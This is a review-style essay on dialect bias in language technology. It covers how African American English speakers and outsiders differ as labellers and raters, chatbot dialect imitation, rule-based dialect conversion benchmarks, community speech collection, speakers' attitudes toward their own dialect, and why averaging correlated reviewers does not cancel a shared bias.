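A more basic limit is that the study treats the speakers' judgments as correct by definition. When SpanEmo finds anger in a tweet and the speakers don't, the study counts this as an error by SpanEmo. This is a reasonable way to define what a tweet expresses to people who write that way, but it means the study can't test whether speakers judge better.

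The speakers' judgments also come from very few people. Two speakers labelled 76% of the dialect-heavy tweets, and a single speaker labelled the other 24%. If one speaker saw no sign of an emotion and the other saw a strong one, the answer key recorded it as slightly present. That happened 26 times for sadness but only four times for anger, so the anger labels are among the more reliable. Four of the twelve labellers were also authors of the paper, so they knew what the study was looking for.

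The speakers found more anger in the tweets than the outsiders did, and more of every other emotion except disgust. This fits badly with the usual account, in which outsiders read anger into AAE and software learns it from their labels. The groups also differed in which tweets they marked. The n-word and words ending in "-ass" influenced the outsiders' labels more than the speakers', and the better detectors' output matched the outsiders' labels more closely for anger, disgust and joy. A company that replaced outside labellers with speakers to reduce the number of posts marked as angry might therefore get more of them, although with better grounds for the label.

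### Rating a chatbot's replies

The native speakers in Fleisig and colleagues' study judged a chatbot's replies to them. The researchers recruited at least eleven speakers of each of ten varieties of English through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Eight of the varieties, including AAE and Indian, Jamaican and Scottish English, lacked official standing by the paper's definition. The other two were standard American and standard British English.

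Each speaker saw twelve messages in their own variety, each with a reply. Six replies came from GPT-3.5 with no instruction about style, three from GPT-3.5 with an instruction to match the style of the message, and three from GPT-4 with the same instruction. The speakers rated every reply from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, which produced 879 rated examples.

| Quality | Ordinary GPT-3.5 replies: eight varieties compared with the two standard ones | Eight varieties: effect of asking GPT-3.5 to imitate | Eight varieties: GPT-4 imitation compared with GPT-3.5 imitation |
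|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | 19% higher | 10% higher | 14% higher |
| Condescension | 15% higher | No significant change | No significant change |
| Comprehension | 9% lower | 6% lower | 10% higher |

These are percentages of an average rating, so they make the differences sound larger than they are. If the standard replies had averaged 2 for stereotyping, a 19% increase would be about 0.4 points.

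The first column of results is also weaker evidence than the other two. Indian English speakers rated replies to Indian English and British speakers rated replies to British English, and the two groups may use a five-point scale differently. The Indian messages were also personal letters, while the standard ones were Reddit posts. The effect of imitation is easier to trust because the same speakers rated replies with and without it. They rated replies as more stereotyped when the model imitated their dialect, and they rated the newer model's replies as both better at comprehension and more stereotyped.

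AAE speakers were an exception, in that they did not find the ordinary replies more stereotyping than speakers of the standard varieties found theirs. Fleisig and colleagues wonder whether developers had worked on AAE in particular. The result could also reflect a limit of the method, since raters with no matched pair to compare would not notice a reply that was slightly less helpful or ambitious.

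The raters' written comments show some of the variation that the averages hide. One Nigerian English speaker was glad that the chatbot was "responding like people like me", while another felt a bit stereotyped. A Singaporean found one reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy", and an AAE speaker was disturbed by the idea of a chatbot reproducing AAE. Most of the raters lived in Europe or North America, because Prolific does not operate in many of the countries concerned. Someone who moved from Lagos to London may react differently to a chatbot's Nigerian English than someone who stayed.

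The two models are now outdated, but some of the pattern has lasted. Fleisig and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's replies kept only 3% of the AAE features in the messages, compared with 78% of the features of standard American English. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), more recent models wrote the next turn of a conversation, with 5,000 attempts for each model and setting. A classifier found at least one of five AAE features in 5.0% of Gemini Flash's turns when it reasoned first, 7.1% when it did not, and 7.5% of a small GPT model's turns. The figure for real people was 14%, though it came from only 100 turns. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three somewhat older models also used too little AAE grammar and wrote stereotyped content about African Americans in an extremely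 positive tone.

A classifier can count AAE features but can't measure whether users want more of them. Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) built chatbots that wrote or spoke in AAE and had AAE speakers evaluate them against chatbots in standard English. The written AAE chatbots did poorly. The speakers did like the spoken ones, at least those that *Finding A Voice* describes as having an African American voice and only subtle AAE features. A developer who relied on feature counts might have concluded that a written chatbot needed more AAE and built one that its intended users liked less.

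### Approving material before release

Labellers and raters usually have no power over what a project publishes. In *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes giving them some. The paper sets out twelve guidelines for building dialect resources, such as dictionaries and labelled collections of text, with help from language models. Models can draft these resources quickly, but they have learned from far more text in the standard variety and tend to shift towards it. Zaghouani's main example is Arabic. Tunisians mark the future tense with "besh", but a model asked for Tunisian may write "sawfa", the form used in the formal written standard.

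Under the fifth guideline, no resource made with a language model is released until native speakers and subject experts have reviewed it for spelling, meaning, fit to the situation and cultural acceptability. The project should choose reviewers from different sub-varieties and backgrounds, and record their disagreements as evidence of how the dialect varies instead of treating them as errors to resolve. A separate guideline gives the community a say in the scope of the resource, the labelling scheme and the terms of release.

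The guideline has no rule for deciding on a release when reviewers disagree about it. Recording the disagreement is sensible for a dictionary, which can list two spellings, but a release must either go ahead or not.

A review gate can also let through a collection in which every item is acceptable but the proportions are wrong. Suppose Tunisian writers use "besh" in 90 of every 100 sentences about the future and a more formal word in the other 10, while a model uses "besh" in 60 of its 100 drafts and the formal word in 40. A reviewer could fairly approve all 100 drafts, because a Tunisian might have written any of them, but the published collection would still make the dialect look closer to Standard Arabic than it is.

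Zaghouani anticipates this problem and calls it prestige drift. In the eleventh guideline, Zaghouani recommends regular audits that compare how often dialect forms occur in the new material and in older collections, and recommends that experts read random samples. Zaghouani singles out small grammatical words, verb forms and conversational markers, where standard forms most often replace dialect ones. The comparison requires a trustworthy older collection, which many dialects lack.

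This is all a proposal, and the paper makes clear that Zaghouani ran no experiments and did not try the guidelines out with people who build such resources. The rationale for the gate is that only community-grounded review can catch the subtle errors that automatic measures miss. The Philadelphia court reporters are good evidence that outsiders would miss many of them. Nobody has yet tested whether native speakers working under this scheme would still catch them after reviewing hundreds of fluent drafts in a week.

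### Checking rules that convert text into a dialect

Researchers who want to test a system on a dialect often have no test written in it. An easy solution is to convert a standard English test by rule, for example by turning "She is tired" into "She tired". The correct answers stay the same as long as the rules preserve the meaning. But a wrong rule can produce sentences that speakers of the dialect wouldn't say, so several teams have asked speakers to check the converted text.

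Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *VALUE*, wrote rules for eleven features of AAE and applied them to GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. They worked with AAE speakers from Atlanta through DataWorks, a Georgia Tech programme that employs people from under-represented groups to label data. Three speakers judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs, comparing the original with the converted version and marking any change that broke the grammar.

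The speakers improved the task before they did it. The team had first asked whether sentences were "acceptable", but the word reminded the speakers of a long history of people calling AAE improper, so the question became "Do the words and the order of the words make sense?" Early disagreements had little to do with grammar and were mostly about whether a person could say such a thing in a given setting without awkwardness, so the speakers helped design a separate ten-point scale for that, from "not very cool" to "cool". An outside team working alone would probably have mistaken these disagreements for disputes about AAE grammar.

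The speakers' influence had limits. They found the "-ass" constructions sensitive because outsiders have so often mistaken them for swearing, so the researchers left them out of the speakers' task. The rule for these constructions stayed in the benchmark, where it altered up to 48% of the sentences in a single test. The speakers did not validate the vocabulary either. A program had learned about 2,000 word substitutions from tweets, such as "bigass" for "huge", and the researchers filtered the list themselves. Those substitutions altered at least half of the sentences in seven of the eight data sets and were the most common change in most of the benchmark.

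For the grammar rules, the results depend heavily on how one counts votes. Here are four of the ten that the speakers checked:

| Rule | At least two of three speakers accepted | All three accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the possessive "'s" ("Rolanda bed") | 97.9% | 85.3% |
| Dropping "is", "are" and similar verbs | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| Dropping "who" or "that" | 94.1% | 58.3% |
| "It's" or "dey" for "there is" | 91.4% | 57.9% |

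For about a third of the conversions, shown in the last row, exactly one of the three speakers objected. That speaker may have been careless, noticed a fault the others missed, or used the form differently, and a majority vote does not distinguish between these cases. Overall agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement statistic that works for more than two reviewers) of 0.26. This is less alarming than it looks, because reviewers who accept nearly everything would agree most of the time by chance, and alpha corrects for chance agreement.

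Speakers objected more often when they were given a different task. To build a more reliable test set, the team let them either confirm that a converted sentence was natural or write their own version. Across seven tests, they confirmed about 11,900 sentences and rewrote about 5,300, or 31%. The share was as high as 48% in two of the tests. These figures are compatible with the high scores in the table, because a sentence can contain several changes, and a sentence that breaks no rule can still be something nobody would say. But a reader who saw only the table would think the converted text was much closer to real AAE than AAE speakers did. Asking reviewers to correct dialect text seems to test it better than asking them to approve it.

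The follow-up project, *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022), was far larger but checked AAE much less thoroughly. The team wrote rules for 189 features across 50 varieties of English, and 72 speakers of ten varieties checked about 19,000 sentence pairs. To screen these speakers, the team gave them a short quiz in which they judged sentences from the linguistics literature. A program then compared each person's answers with what linguists know about the variety the person claimed to speak. This is safer than recruiting by race, but it may turn away real speakers whose usage has changed since linguists described it.

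The paper gives accuracy figures for 92 of the rules, and a majority of speakers accepted each of these rules more than 81% of the time. But 29 of the 72 speakers spoke Chicano English and only one spoke urban AAE, so there could be no majority vote for AAE. Eleven speakers checked the rules for Indian English, where small errors again added up. Speakers accepted 66.1% of whole converted questions in Indian English, compared with 82.7% in Chicano English, which needed fewer changes.

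The rules in VALUE mostly concern grammar. *PhonATe*, by Deas, Grieser and colleagues, added spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which used both sets of rules, reports that AAE-speaking linguistics students checked ten PhonATe rules on social media posts. The students reported that the rules preserved meaning well but that the resulting text was only moderately natural.

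Moderate naturalness can matter a great deal once other people build on the rules. *Rejected Dialects* tested 17 reward models, and all 17 gave lower average scores to converted AAE than to the standard originals. Only six did so when people had written both the AAE and the standard versions. Some of that difference may come from the material, since the human texts were largely social media posts with no prompt attached, which reward models don't normally score. The models may also have been marking down awkward writing, not just AAE. The students' check could not rule this out, because they had confirmed the converted text's meaning but doubted how natural it was.

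### Collecting speech

Even careful reviewers cannot help when the dialect is missing from the data. Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, explains that Black users of Google's voice products shift away from AAE so that the products will understand them. Recordings from those products therefore contain little natural AAE, and better labels would not change that.

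Heldreth, who leads a research team at Google, announced Project Elevate Black Voices, in which Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, set out to collect AAE speech directly. Howard recruited the participants and managed the contractors, while Google provided the funding and technical infrastructure and did user research. Heldreth writes that in earlier projects of this kind, outside contractors gathered the speech and did not always know the culture well.

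According to Howard University, the team recruited participants at events in several cities, where local Black panellists discussed technology and Black culture with the audience. People could ask uncomfortable questions about data privacy, and at the end the team invited them to sign up for three weeks of recording. This is slower than buying recordings from a contractor, but people who distrust a technology company are unlikely to speak naturally when it records them.

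The project had 600 hours of speech from 32 states by the time of the release, which Black America Web (2025) covered in June. Mojarad and Tang studied speech recognition errors using a smaller collection of about 160 hours, which linguists built from interviews.

Howard owns the recordings and decides who may license them. At first it made them available only to historically Black colleges and universities and said it would consider other applicants later. No other design in this section gives a community institution control over how people use its members' contributions. But Google may use the recordings to improve its own products, so the restriction falls mainly on Google's competitors and outside researchers.

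Howard's AAE experts also worked with the contractors who transcribed the recordings. One of the experts, David Green, told Heldreth that guides to the nuances of Black speech would be important. The guides could matter as much as the recordings, because transcribers tend to tidy the grammar, and a speech recogniser trained on their transcripts learns to do the same.

Similar projects exist on a larger scale for whole languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a paper about speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, describes funding and support for two such projects. African Next Voices aims to record tens of thousands of hours in up to twenty African languages. Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation project that collects donated recordings, gained more than 170 new language communities. These languages usually have no existing data. Speakers of a stigmatised dialect face the further problem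 that developers may believe their existing data cover the dialect.

### Whether the systems improved

Speakers in these projects supplied meaning that outsiders had missed, but most of the projects only measured judgements. Fleisig and colleagues' raters helped researchers understand two models, but the study did not change the models. Howard's release gives no figures for how much any recogniser improved.

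Dorn and colleagues tried to pass speakers' knowledge to a model. They picked tweets that the outside authors had misunderstood, had AAE-speaking authors write explanations of them, and put three worked examples into the prompt. Accuracy barely changed, but three examples are few, so the result is weak evidence about what training on speakers' labels would do. The ModelCitizens project did train toxicity detectors on labels that included those from members of the groups discussed.

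The clearest before-and-after results come from the conversion rules. Ziems and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on the standard tests alone and then on the standard and converted tests together. With the converted text added, its accuracy on the AAE sentences that speakers had confirmed or rewritten rose in most tests:

| Test | Trained on standard text only | Trained on standard text and converted AAE |
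|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| Whether a passage answers a question | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.1% | 83.3% |

The model's scores did not fall on the standard versions of these tests. Ziems and colleagues found larger gains in the later project. On Indian English questions that speakers had corrected, RoBERTa's score rose from 77.7 to 80.5 out of 100 after training on text converted to Indian English, compared with 81.8 on the standard questions. For urban AAE, it rose from 76.6 to 81.1, but speakers had not corrected the AAE questions, so a model trained on the output of the rules that produced them had an unfair advantage.

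These systems improved, but it is hard to attribute the improvement to the reviewers. In both projects the training text came directly from the rules, which the researchers had taken from decades of linguistic fieldwork. The speakers' corrections were used in the test sets and not in training, so they made the measurement more trustworthy without changing the model.

The speech projects have a similar difficulty. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition for African Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that a community project collected over 120 hours of Yoruba from 250 speakers. Further training on these recordings cut a recogniser's word error rate from 28% to 17%. That is a large improvement for users, but Yoruba is a language, not a dialect, and 120 hours of recordings from a commercial contractor might have achieved much the same.

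None of the studies described here isolated what the reviewers contribute. That would require building one system twice from the same dialect text, once with speakers' labels and once with outsiders', and comparing the two versions on matched pairs.

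## When dialect speakers share the prejudice against their own dialect

Projects that recruit dialect speakers as reviewers usually assume that they will judge their own dialect fairly. These speakers avoid most misunderstandings because they know what the dialect's sentences mean. But they can still be prejudiced against it, because they went to the same schools as everyone else and heard the same things about how educated people talk.

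### One speaker heard as two people

Some of the oldest evidence comes from Montreal. In 1958 and 1959, Wallace Lambert and colleagues recorded four bilingual men reading the same philosophical passage in French and in English. They mixed these eight recordings with two other voices and played them to college students, who thought they were hearing ten different men. The students rated each voice for intelligence, dependability and other traits. Since the same man spoke in both "guises", a gap between his two ratings should reflect the listener's attitude to the language and not to his voice. This is the matched-guise technique, which Hofmann and colleagues later adapted to make their matched pairs.

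Both the English-speaking and the French-speaking students rated the English guises more favourably. At the time, English speakers held far more than their share of the city's well-paid jobs. Kircher (2014), in *Thirty Years After Bill 101*, attributes the French speakers' ratings to the tendency of subordinate groups to adopt society's view of them as inferior.

The design probably exaggerated the effect. All the English guises sounded middle class, but Preston (1963) points out in *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices* that one of the men spoke a rural, lower-class French. Some listeners may have rated him lower because of his class. One of the two people who presented the study to the French speakers also had a noticeable English accent, which may have made the listeners more polite about English.

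Preston ran a new experiment with eight speakers who sounded educated and middle class in both languages. Four of them spoke Canadian French and four spoke the French of France, so the experiment tested attitudes to Canadian French as well as to French in general. The listeners were 80 English Canadian and 92 French Canadian students.

The French Canadian students generally rated European French above English, and Canadian French below it. They judged the women most harshly. Both male and female students rated women speaking Canadian French as less intelligent, less likeable and less affectionate than the same women speaking English. The English Canadian students rated these women as more intelligent when they spoke French. If the students had been reviewing a language system, the English Canadians would have treated the women's dialect more favourably than reviewers from the dialect's own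 community.

The pattern had exceptions. French Canadian women thought the men sounded more ambitious and had a better sense of humour in Canadian French than in English. Individual voices also mattered more than language, since significant differences between two speakers of the same kind were almost twice as common as those between guises. Preston had only two speakers of each kind and ran 288 significance tests on the guises (18 traits, four kinds of speaker, four groups of listeners), so some individual results are probably due to chance.

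Attitudes like these can change. In 1977, Quebec passed a law to make French the main language of work and education. According to Kircher, a 1984 experiment found that young French speakers in Montreal still gave English higher status but now felt as much attachment to French as to English. Speakers of a minority variety don't always look down on it. In a matched-guise test by Rodrigo Tamarit, 105 French-English bilinguals in Manitoba had positive attitudes to the local French. A project leader therefore can't assume either that community reviewers are prejudiced or that they are fair.

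### Status and solidarity

Researchers usually sort such ratings into two groups. Status ratings, such as "intelligent", "educated" and "professional", concern success and competence. Solidarity ratings, such as "warm" and "likeable", concern closeness and belonging. Speakers can rate their own dialect low on status and high on solidarity without contradicting themselves. For example, someone may love how their grandmother talks but avoid talking that way in a job interview.

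In *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, Soukup describes trying out a matched-guise test in Oman, where Baluchi is a minority language, on a man whose aunt had made the recordings. He lived with her, recognised her voice and obviously knew how educated she was, but he still rated her as much less educated in Baluchi than in Arabic, though a bit more likeable. One listener is weak evidence, and his own Baluchi was mostly passive.

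Soukup has also studied television debates in Austria, where practically everyone understands both the local dialect and standard German. Speakers in these debates shift into dialect to express hostility and make their opponents look bad. This works only if the audience associates the dialect with something unflattering, and much of that audience speaks it at home. Of 123 Austrian students Soukup surveyed, 89 named the dialect as their mother tongue or as one of two.

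Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is correct and that the others are failed attempts at it. People who speak those other varieties can hold this belief too. Linguistic insecurity is the unease of speakers who suspect that their own way of talking is wrong. An insecure reviewer might "correct" a transcript of their own dialect, or reject a good sentence because they would be embarrassed to see it in print.

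The two groups of traits are not always easy to tell apart. "Trustworthy" normally counts as a solidarity trait, because people trust members of their own group. But it can also mean "likely to be right", which is closer to status. When a reviewer gives a dialect-speaking chatbot a low score for trustworthiness, the project leader can't tell which meaning the reviewer had in mind.

*Annotators with Attitudes* cites a 2008 study by Jacquelyn Rahman of middle-class African Americans as evidence that perceptions of AAE vary within the Black community. A project that hires three AAE speakers may get three different attitudes, or three similar ones that are not typical of other speakers.

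### Black and white raters of AAE posts

*Annotators with Attitudes* is the most direct test of whether Black raters are more lenient than white raters towards posts in AAE. It contains two studies, both with American crowdworkers.

In the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five were in AAE without swearing, five contained swearing but no AAE, and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The raters then completed several questionnaires about their attitudes. One measured traditionalism (valuing obedience, self-discipline and custom), and another measured racist beliefs, such as that minorities are "too demanding in their push for equal rights". A third measured something close to standard language ideology, with statements such as "There exists such a thing as good proper English".

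The researchers had expected white raters to find the AAE posts more offensive than Black raters did, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly (d = 0.14, p > 0.1). Here d is the difference between the groups' average ratings, divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. Black raters did find the anti-Black posts more offensive than white raters did (d = 0.30).

In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, 270 of them in AAE. Two Black raters, two white liberals and two white conservatives rated each post. The raters' race again made no significant difference to the ratings of AAE posts. However, conservatives and traditionalists rated these posts as more offensive in a statistical model that allowed for some raters being harsher in general. Conservatives also rated them as more racist, especially the posts containing the n-word.

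These results don't show that Black and white raters judge AAE identically. About 83 of the 641 raters in the first study were Black, and I roughly estimate that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from -0.09 to 0.37. The upper end exceeds the gap the study detected on anti-Black posts. There were also only five AAE posts, and raters found them less offensive on average than the swearing. If nearly everyone thinks a post is harmless, the groups' ratings can't differ much.

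The raters gave their race but not their dialect, so the result is only indirect evidence about recruiting dialect speakers. Equal averages can also hide disagreement about which posts are offensive, as Dorn and colleagues found when they compared AAE speakers' labels with outsiders'. *Annotators with Attitudes* reports a hint of such disagreement. Perspective's toxicity scores for AAE posts matched white raters' judgements slightly better than Black raters', but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

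The traditionalists in the second study may have been reacting to swearing and not to the dialect. AAE posts in that study could also contain swearing, and the first study had shown that traditionalists dislike swearing in posts with no AAE (r = 0.25). When the AAE posts contained no swearing, neither traditionalism nor conservatism predicted how offensive people found them.

Belief in "good proper English" did not predict harsher ratings of AAE posts in either study, though the researchers had expected it to. This may be because raters judged whether posts were offensive or racist. Someone who thinks AAE is bad English could easily find an AAE post harmless and still reject its author for a job. These ratings therefore don't show that Black and white raters would also agree about whether an AAE speaker sounds intelligent.

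### Disagreement within a community

Reviewers from one community may also disagree so much that it is hard to say what a fair judgement would be. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, using slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed and use for themselves with pride or affection. The study concerns single words, not dialect, but one of them is the n-word, and outsiders' reactions to it account for some of the bias against AAE posts.

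The researchers chose 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and an anti-gay slur. Six to nine members of the targeted group labelled each set, 21 people in all. For each post, they judged whether the slur was derogatory, whether it was reclaimed, and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech. They answered the last question twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not.

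The table gives the agreement statistic Krippendorff's alpha, for which Chance and colleagues treat 0.80 as high.

| Question | N-word | Anti-gay slur | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| What kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Report it if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is not? | -0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

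The annotators all agreed on the kind of reclaimed use for only 3% to 7% of posts, and in nearly all of those they saw no reclaimed use.

Some of the disagreement came from the posts. The annotators saw only the text, without the profile or conversation around it, and two of them read the same joke about a "lemonade moment" in opposite ways because only one thought of Beyoncé. Some of the posts containing the b-word were about dogs. The negative alpha for the n-word may also be misleading. Nearly everyone may want to report outsiders who use the word, and alpha can be low when most answers are the same, as it was for the AAE speakers who checked Ziems and colleagues' grammar rules.

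Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest that much of the rest was real. "Different people are just going to have a different emotional response", one interviewee said. One trans interviewee did not feel entitled to reclaim the anti-gay slur, which they associated with gay men. Another had grown up in Nigeria, where other slurs were more common.

Chance and colleagues conclude that recruiting members of a community is not enough to produce reliable labels. Their conclusion is fair for these words, but they had no outside annotators for comparison, and outsiders might have agreed even less. They also recruited through networks for AI researchers, such as Black in AI, and did not train the annotators. Community reviewers can be much more consistent on other questions, as AAE speakers were when they labelled anger for Dorn and colleagues.

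Low agreement is not evidence of a shared prejudice, because the six annotators would have agreed more if they had all held the same prejudice against a word. But a project leader who finds one reviewer harsher than the rest can't simply call that reviewer biased, because the community has no settled view to compare them against.

### Whether AAE speakers want chatbots to use AAE

Reviewers' choices between a chatbot's replies are also hard to interpret. Speakers of African American English (AAE) who prefer replies in standard English may be prejudiced against AAE, or they may have a reasonable view of how a machine should talk.

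Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans who were familiar with AAE which dialect they wanted a language model to use in seven situations. For each, participants could choose standard English always, AAE always, automatic matching of the user's dialect, a setting to switch between the two, or no preference. Most answers favoured either standard English or the switch setting. People leaned towards standard English for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages.

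Sandoval and colleagues suggest that people want standard English in formal situations because it seems professional. That is plausible, but the answer options don't record people's reasons. Someone who chose standard English for email might think AAE is bad English, or might have a boss who thinks so.

A further 228 Black Americans rated how strongly they agreed that short texts contained features of AAE, on a scale from -2 (disagreement) to 2 (agreement), without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. GPT-4o-mini's imitations of AAE interviews scored 1.18, the real interviews 0.18, and real tweets from a collection of AAE -0.57. Newer models may do better or worse, but the ratings are a reason for caution about using "sounds like AAE" as a measure of quality. Real speakers mix AAE with standard English, and a reviewer who expects AAE in every line may prefer an exaggerated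 imitation to a real example.

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) studied both what people say they want and what they do. They recruited 498 Black Americans and checked that they used AAE. Each participant watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated chatbot suggested answers, in standard English for one video and in AAE for the other. Participants could accept a suggestion or work out the answer themselves, and believed they would earn points for accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones.

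Speakers of African American English (AAE) relied more on a chatbot that used standard English than on one that used AAE, although the researchers had predicted that people would rely more on a chatbot that used their own dialect. They also trusted the standard English chatbot more, found it less frustrating and preferred it overall.

Reliance is a revealing measure here because a suggestion's dialect has no bearing on the colour of a watch. The result looks like a status judgement, in which standard English sounds more likely to be right. But participants knew that a machine was writing the AAE, and they may have distrusted a machine that imitated Black speakers. Basoah and colleagues could have separated these explanations by telling some participants that the AAE suggestions came from an AAE speaker. If those participants had trusted the suggestions as much as standard English ones, the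 problem would be the imitation rather than the dialect.

The same study included 487 speakers of queer slang, who also relied more on the standard chatbot but had no significant preference for it. How much people rely on a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to whether they prefer it.

*Finding A Voice* offers some evidence that imitation is part of the problem. The twelve AAE speakers who rated its written chatbots scored standard English higher, especially for trustworthiness and for suiting the chatbot's role, such as doctor or teacher. The versions with the most AAE got the lowest ratings, but they were also full of words respelled to suggest pronunciation. Some raters said that most of the models sounded like a young man, when they were supposed to sound like a middle-aged woman.

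The most successful spoken chatbot had an African American voice and standard wording. It scored higher than a chatbot with a standard American voice on comprehension, similarity to the user and suitability for its role, among other qualities. Listeners who looked down on anyone who sounded Black would not have rated it so highly. The study's listeners may still have thought AAE grammar was out of place in a doctor's surgery. Only eight people rated speech, all of them students at one university, so the results are inconclusive.

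### Prejudice, prediction and preference

Suppose an AAE speaker reviews replies for a bank's chatbot and always picks the standard version. The bank's record of her choices doesn't show why she made them. She may be prejudiced, believing that people who use AAE are less competent. She may not believe this herself but expect the bank's customers to think so. Or she may just not want her bank to talk to her the way her cousins do.

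The bank should respond differently depending on which one it is. If she is prejudiced, her choice is an error, even though she speaks the dialect.

AAE speakers can be right when they predict that others will judge their dialect harshly. The models in Törnberg's tests were less likely to call AAE writers hireable, so an AAE speaker who tells a friend to write a cover letter in standard English is giving sound advice, and a writing assistant that does the same may be useful. But a moderator who flags an AAE post because other people would find it offensive is enforcing a prejudice that the moderator doesn't hold. Asking community reviewers to predict what others will think can therefore bring outsiders' prejudice back into a system meant to be free of it.

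A preference isn't an error, but it is evidence only about the person who has it. The bank can reasonably send her the standard replies she wants, but her preference is a poor reason to send them to a customer who would rather have AAE.

The wording of the question largely decides which of these a project measures:

| Question about an AAE text | What a low score is likely to reflect |
|---|---|
| Is this clear to you? | The reviewer's own understanding |
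| Would you like a chatbot to write to you this way? | The reviewer's preference |
| Would most employers think this is professional? | A prediction about other people |
| Is the writer intelligent? | The reviewer's attitude to the speaker |
| Is this professional? | Any mixture of attitude, prediction and knowledge of convention |

"Is this professional?" is probably the worst of these questions, although it sounds the most natural. A "no" may reflect only convention, as with the models in Törnberg's tests. "Is this clear to you?" is much safer, especially if the reviewer also has to paraphrase the text.

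Several of the studies above combine questions that would have been better kept separate. *Annotators with Attitudes* asked raters how offensive each post seemed "to you" and how offensive it could seem "to anyone", and averaged the two answers. The answers were strongly correlated, but the average still mixes the rater's own reaction with a prediction. Suppose a Black rater gives an AAE post 1 out of 5 for herself and 4 for anyone, because she knows how some people react to AAE, and a white rater gives it 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so the study would show no difference between them even though their attitudes to the post differ.

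Asking people directly about prejudice won't always reveal it, because they may give the answer they think they should. Kircher gave 147 young Montrealers a questionnaire and a matched-guise test in 2007. In the questionnaire, they seemed to recognise that they were expected to feel attached to French. In the matched-guise test, where they didn't know the study was about their attitudes to languages, they were warmer towards English. An AAE speaker who sincerely tells a project leader that AAE is as good as any other English might still rate its speakers as less intelligent.

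Preference is also hard to separate from prejudice. *Finding A Voice* raises the possibility that people prefer standard English from chatbots because technology has nearly always used it, and that their preferences might change with exposure to something else. Someone who has only heard machines mock AAE has good reason to want machines to avoid it. That preference is real and developers should respect it, but it is weak evidence of what the same person would want from a chatbot that used AAE well.

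Chatbot developers can avoid much of this problem by letting users choose which dialect the chatbot uses, as many of Sandoval and colleagues' participants wanted. A user who picks standard English doesn't have to explain why. People judged by a moderation filter or a hiring system don't have that choice, so it still matters whether a reviewer marked down their dialect out of prejudice.

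## Why adding reviewers does not cancel a bias they share

Most projects have several people review each item and then average their ratings or take a vote. This works well against careless mistakes, since two reviewers rarely make the same one on the same item, but it does not correct a mistake that all the reviewers make.

### Averaging ratings

A simple model separates the two kinds of error:

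rating = true value + shared dialect error + individual error

The shared dialect error is how far too high or too low reviewers rate posts in the dialect on average. Individual error is the rest of a reviewer's error, from causes such as tiredness or a misread word, and it averages to zero over many ratings. When n reviewers rate a post, the typical individual error in their average is one reviewer's typical individual error divided by √n. The shared error stays the same size because every rating contains it.

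Suppose a slightly rude AAE post deserves 2 on a five-point scale of offensiveness. Outside reviewers rate such posts 0.8 points too high on average, and their individual ratings typically vary around that average by about 1 point. Four reviewers will give a mean rating of about 2.8, give or take 0.5, and a hundred will give about 2.8, give or take 0.1. The project has paid 96 more people for a more precise estimate that is still 0.8 points too high, and its leader now has what looks like strong evidence against the correct rating of 2.

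Reviewers can also share errors that vary from post to post. Outsiders may all misread "He stay acting stupid" and all understand the next sentence. The correlation r between reviewers' errors measures how far they go wrong on the same posts. If one reviewer's errors have variance σ², the average of n reviewers has variance (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). Independent reviewers would bring it down to σ²/n, so the n reviewers are worth a smaller number of independent ones:

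effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten reviewers whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.3 are equivalent to 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent reviewers. Hiring more people barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is about 3.3.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language-model judges from seven companies. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task unrelated to dialect. On the main data set their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.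 Their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

Kohli's figures for human annotators are better, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes depending on the data set. But the study defined the right answer as whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so it could not have detected a mistake that most people make.

Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, though it outperformed every individual judge. Mixing families may help less with dialect bias, since all 19 models that Törnberg tested, from nine organisations, rated AAE lower for professional tone.

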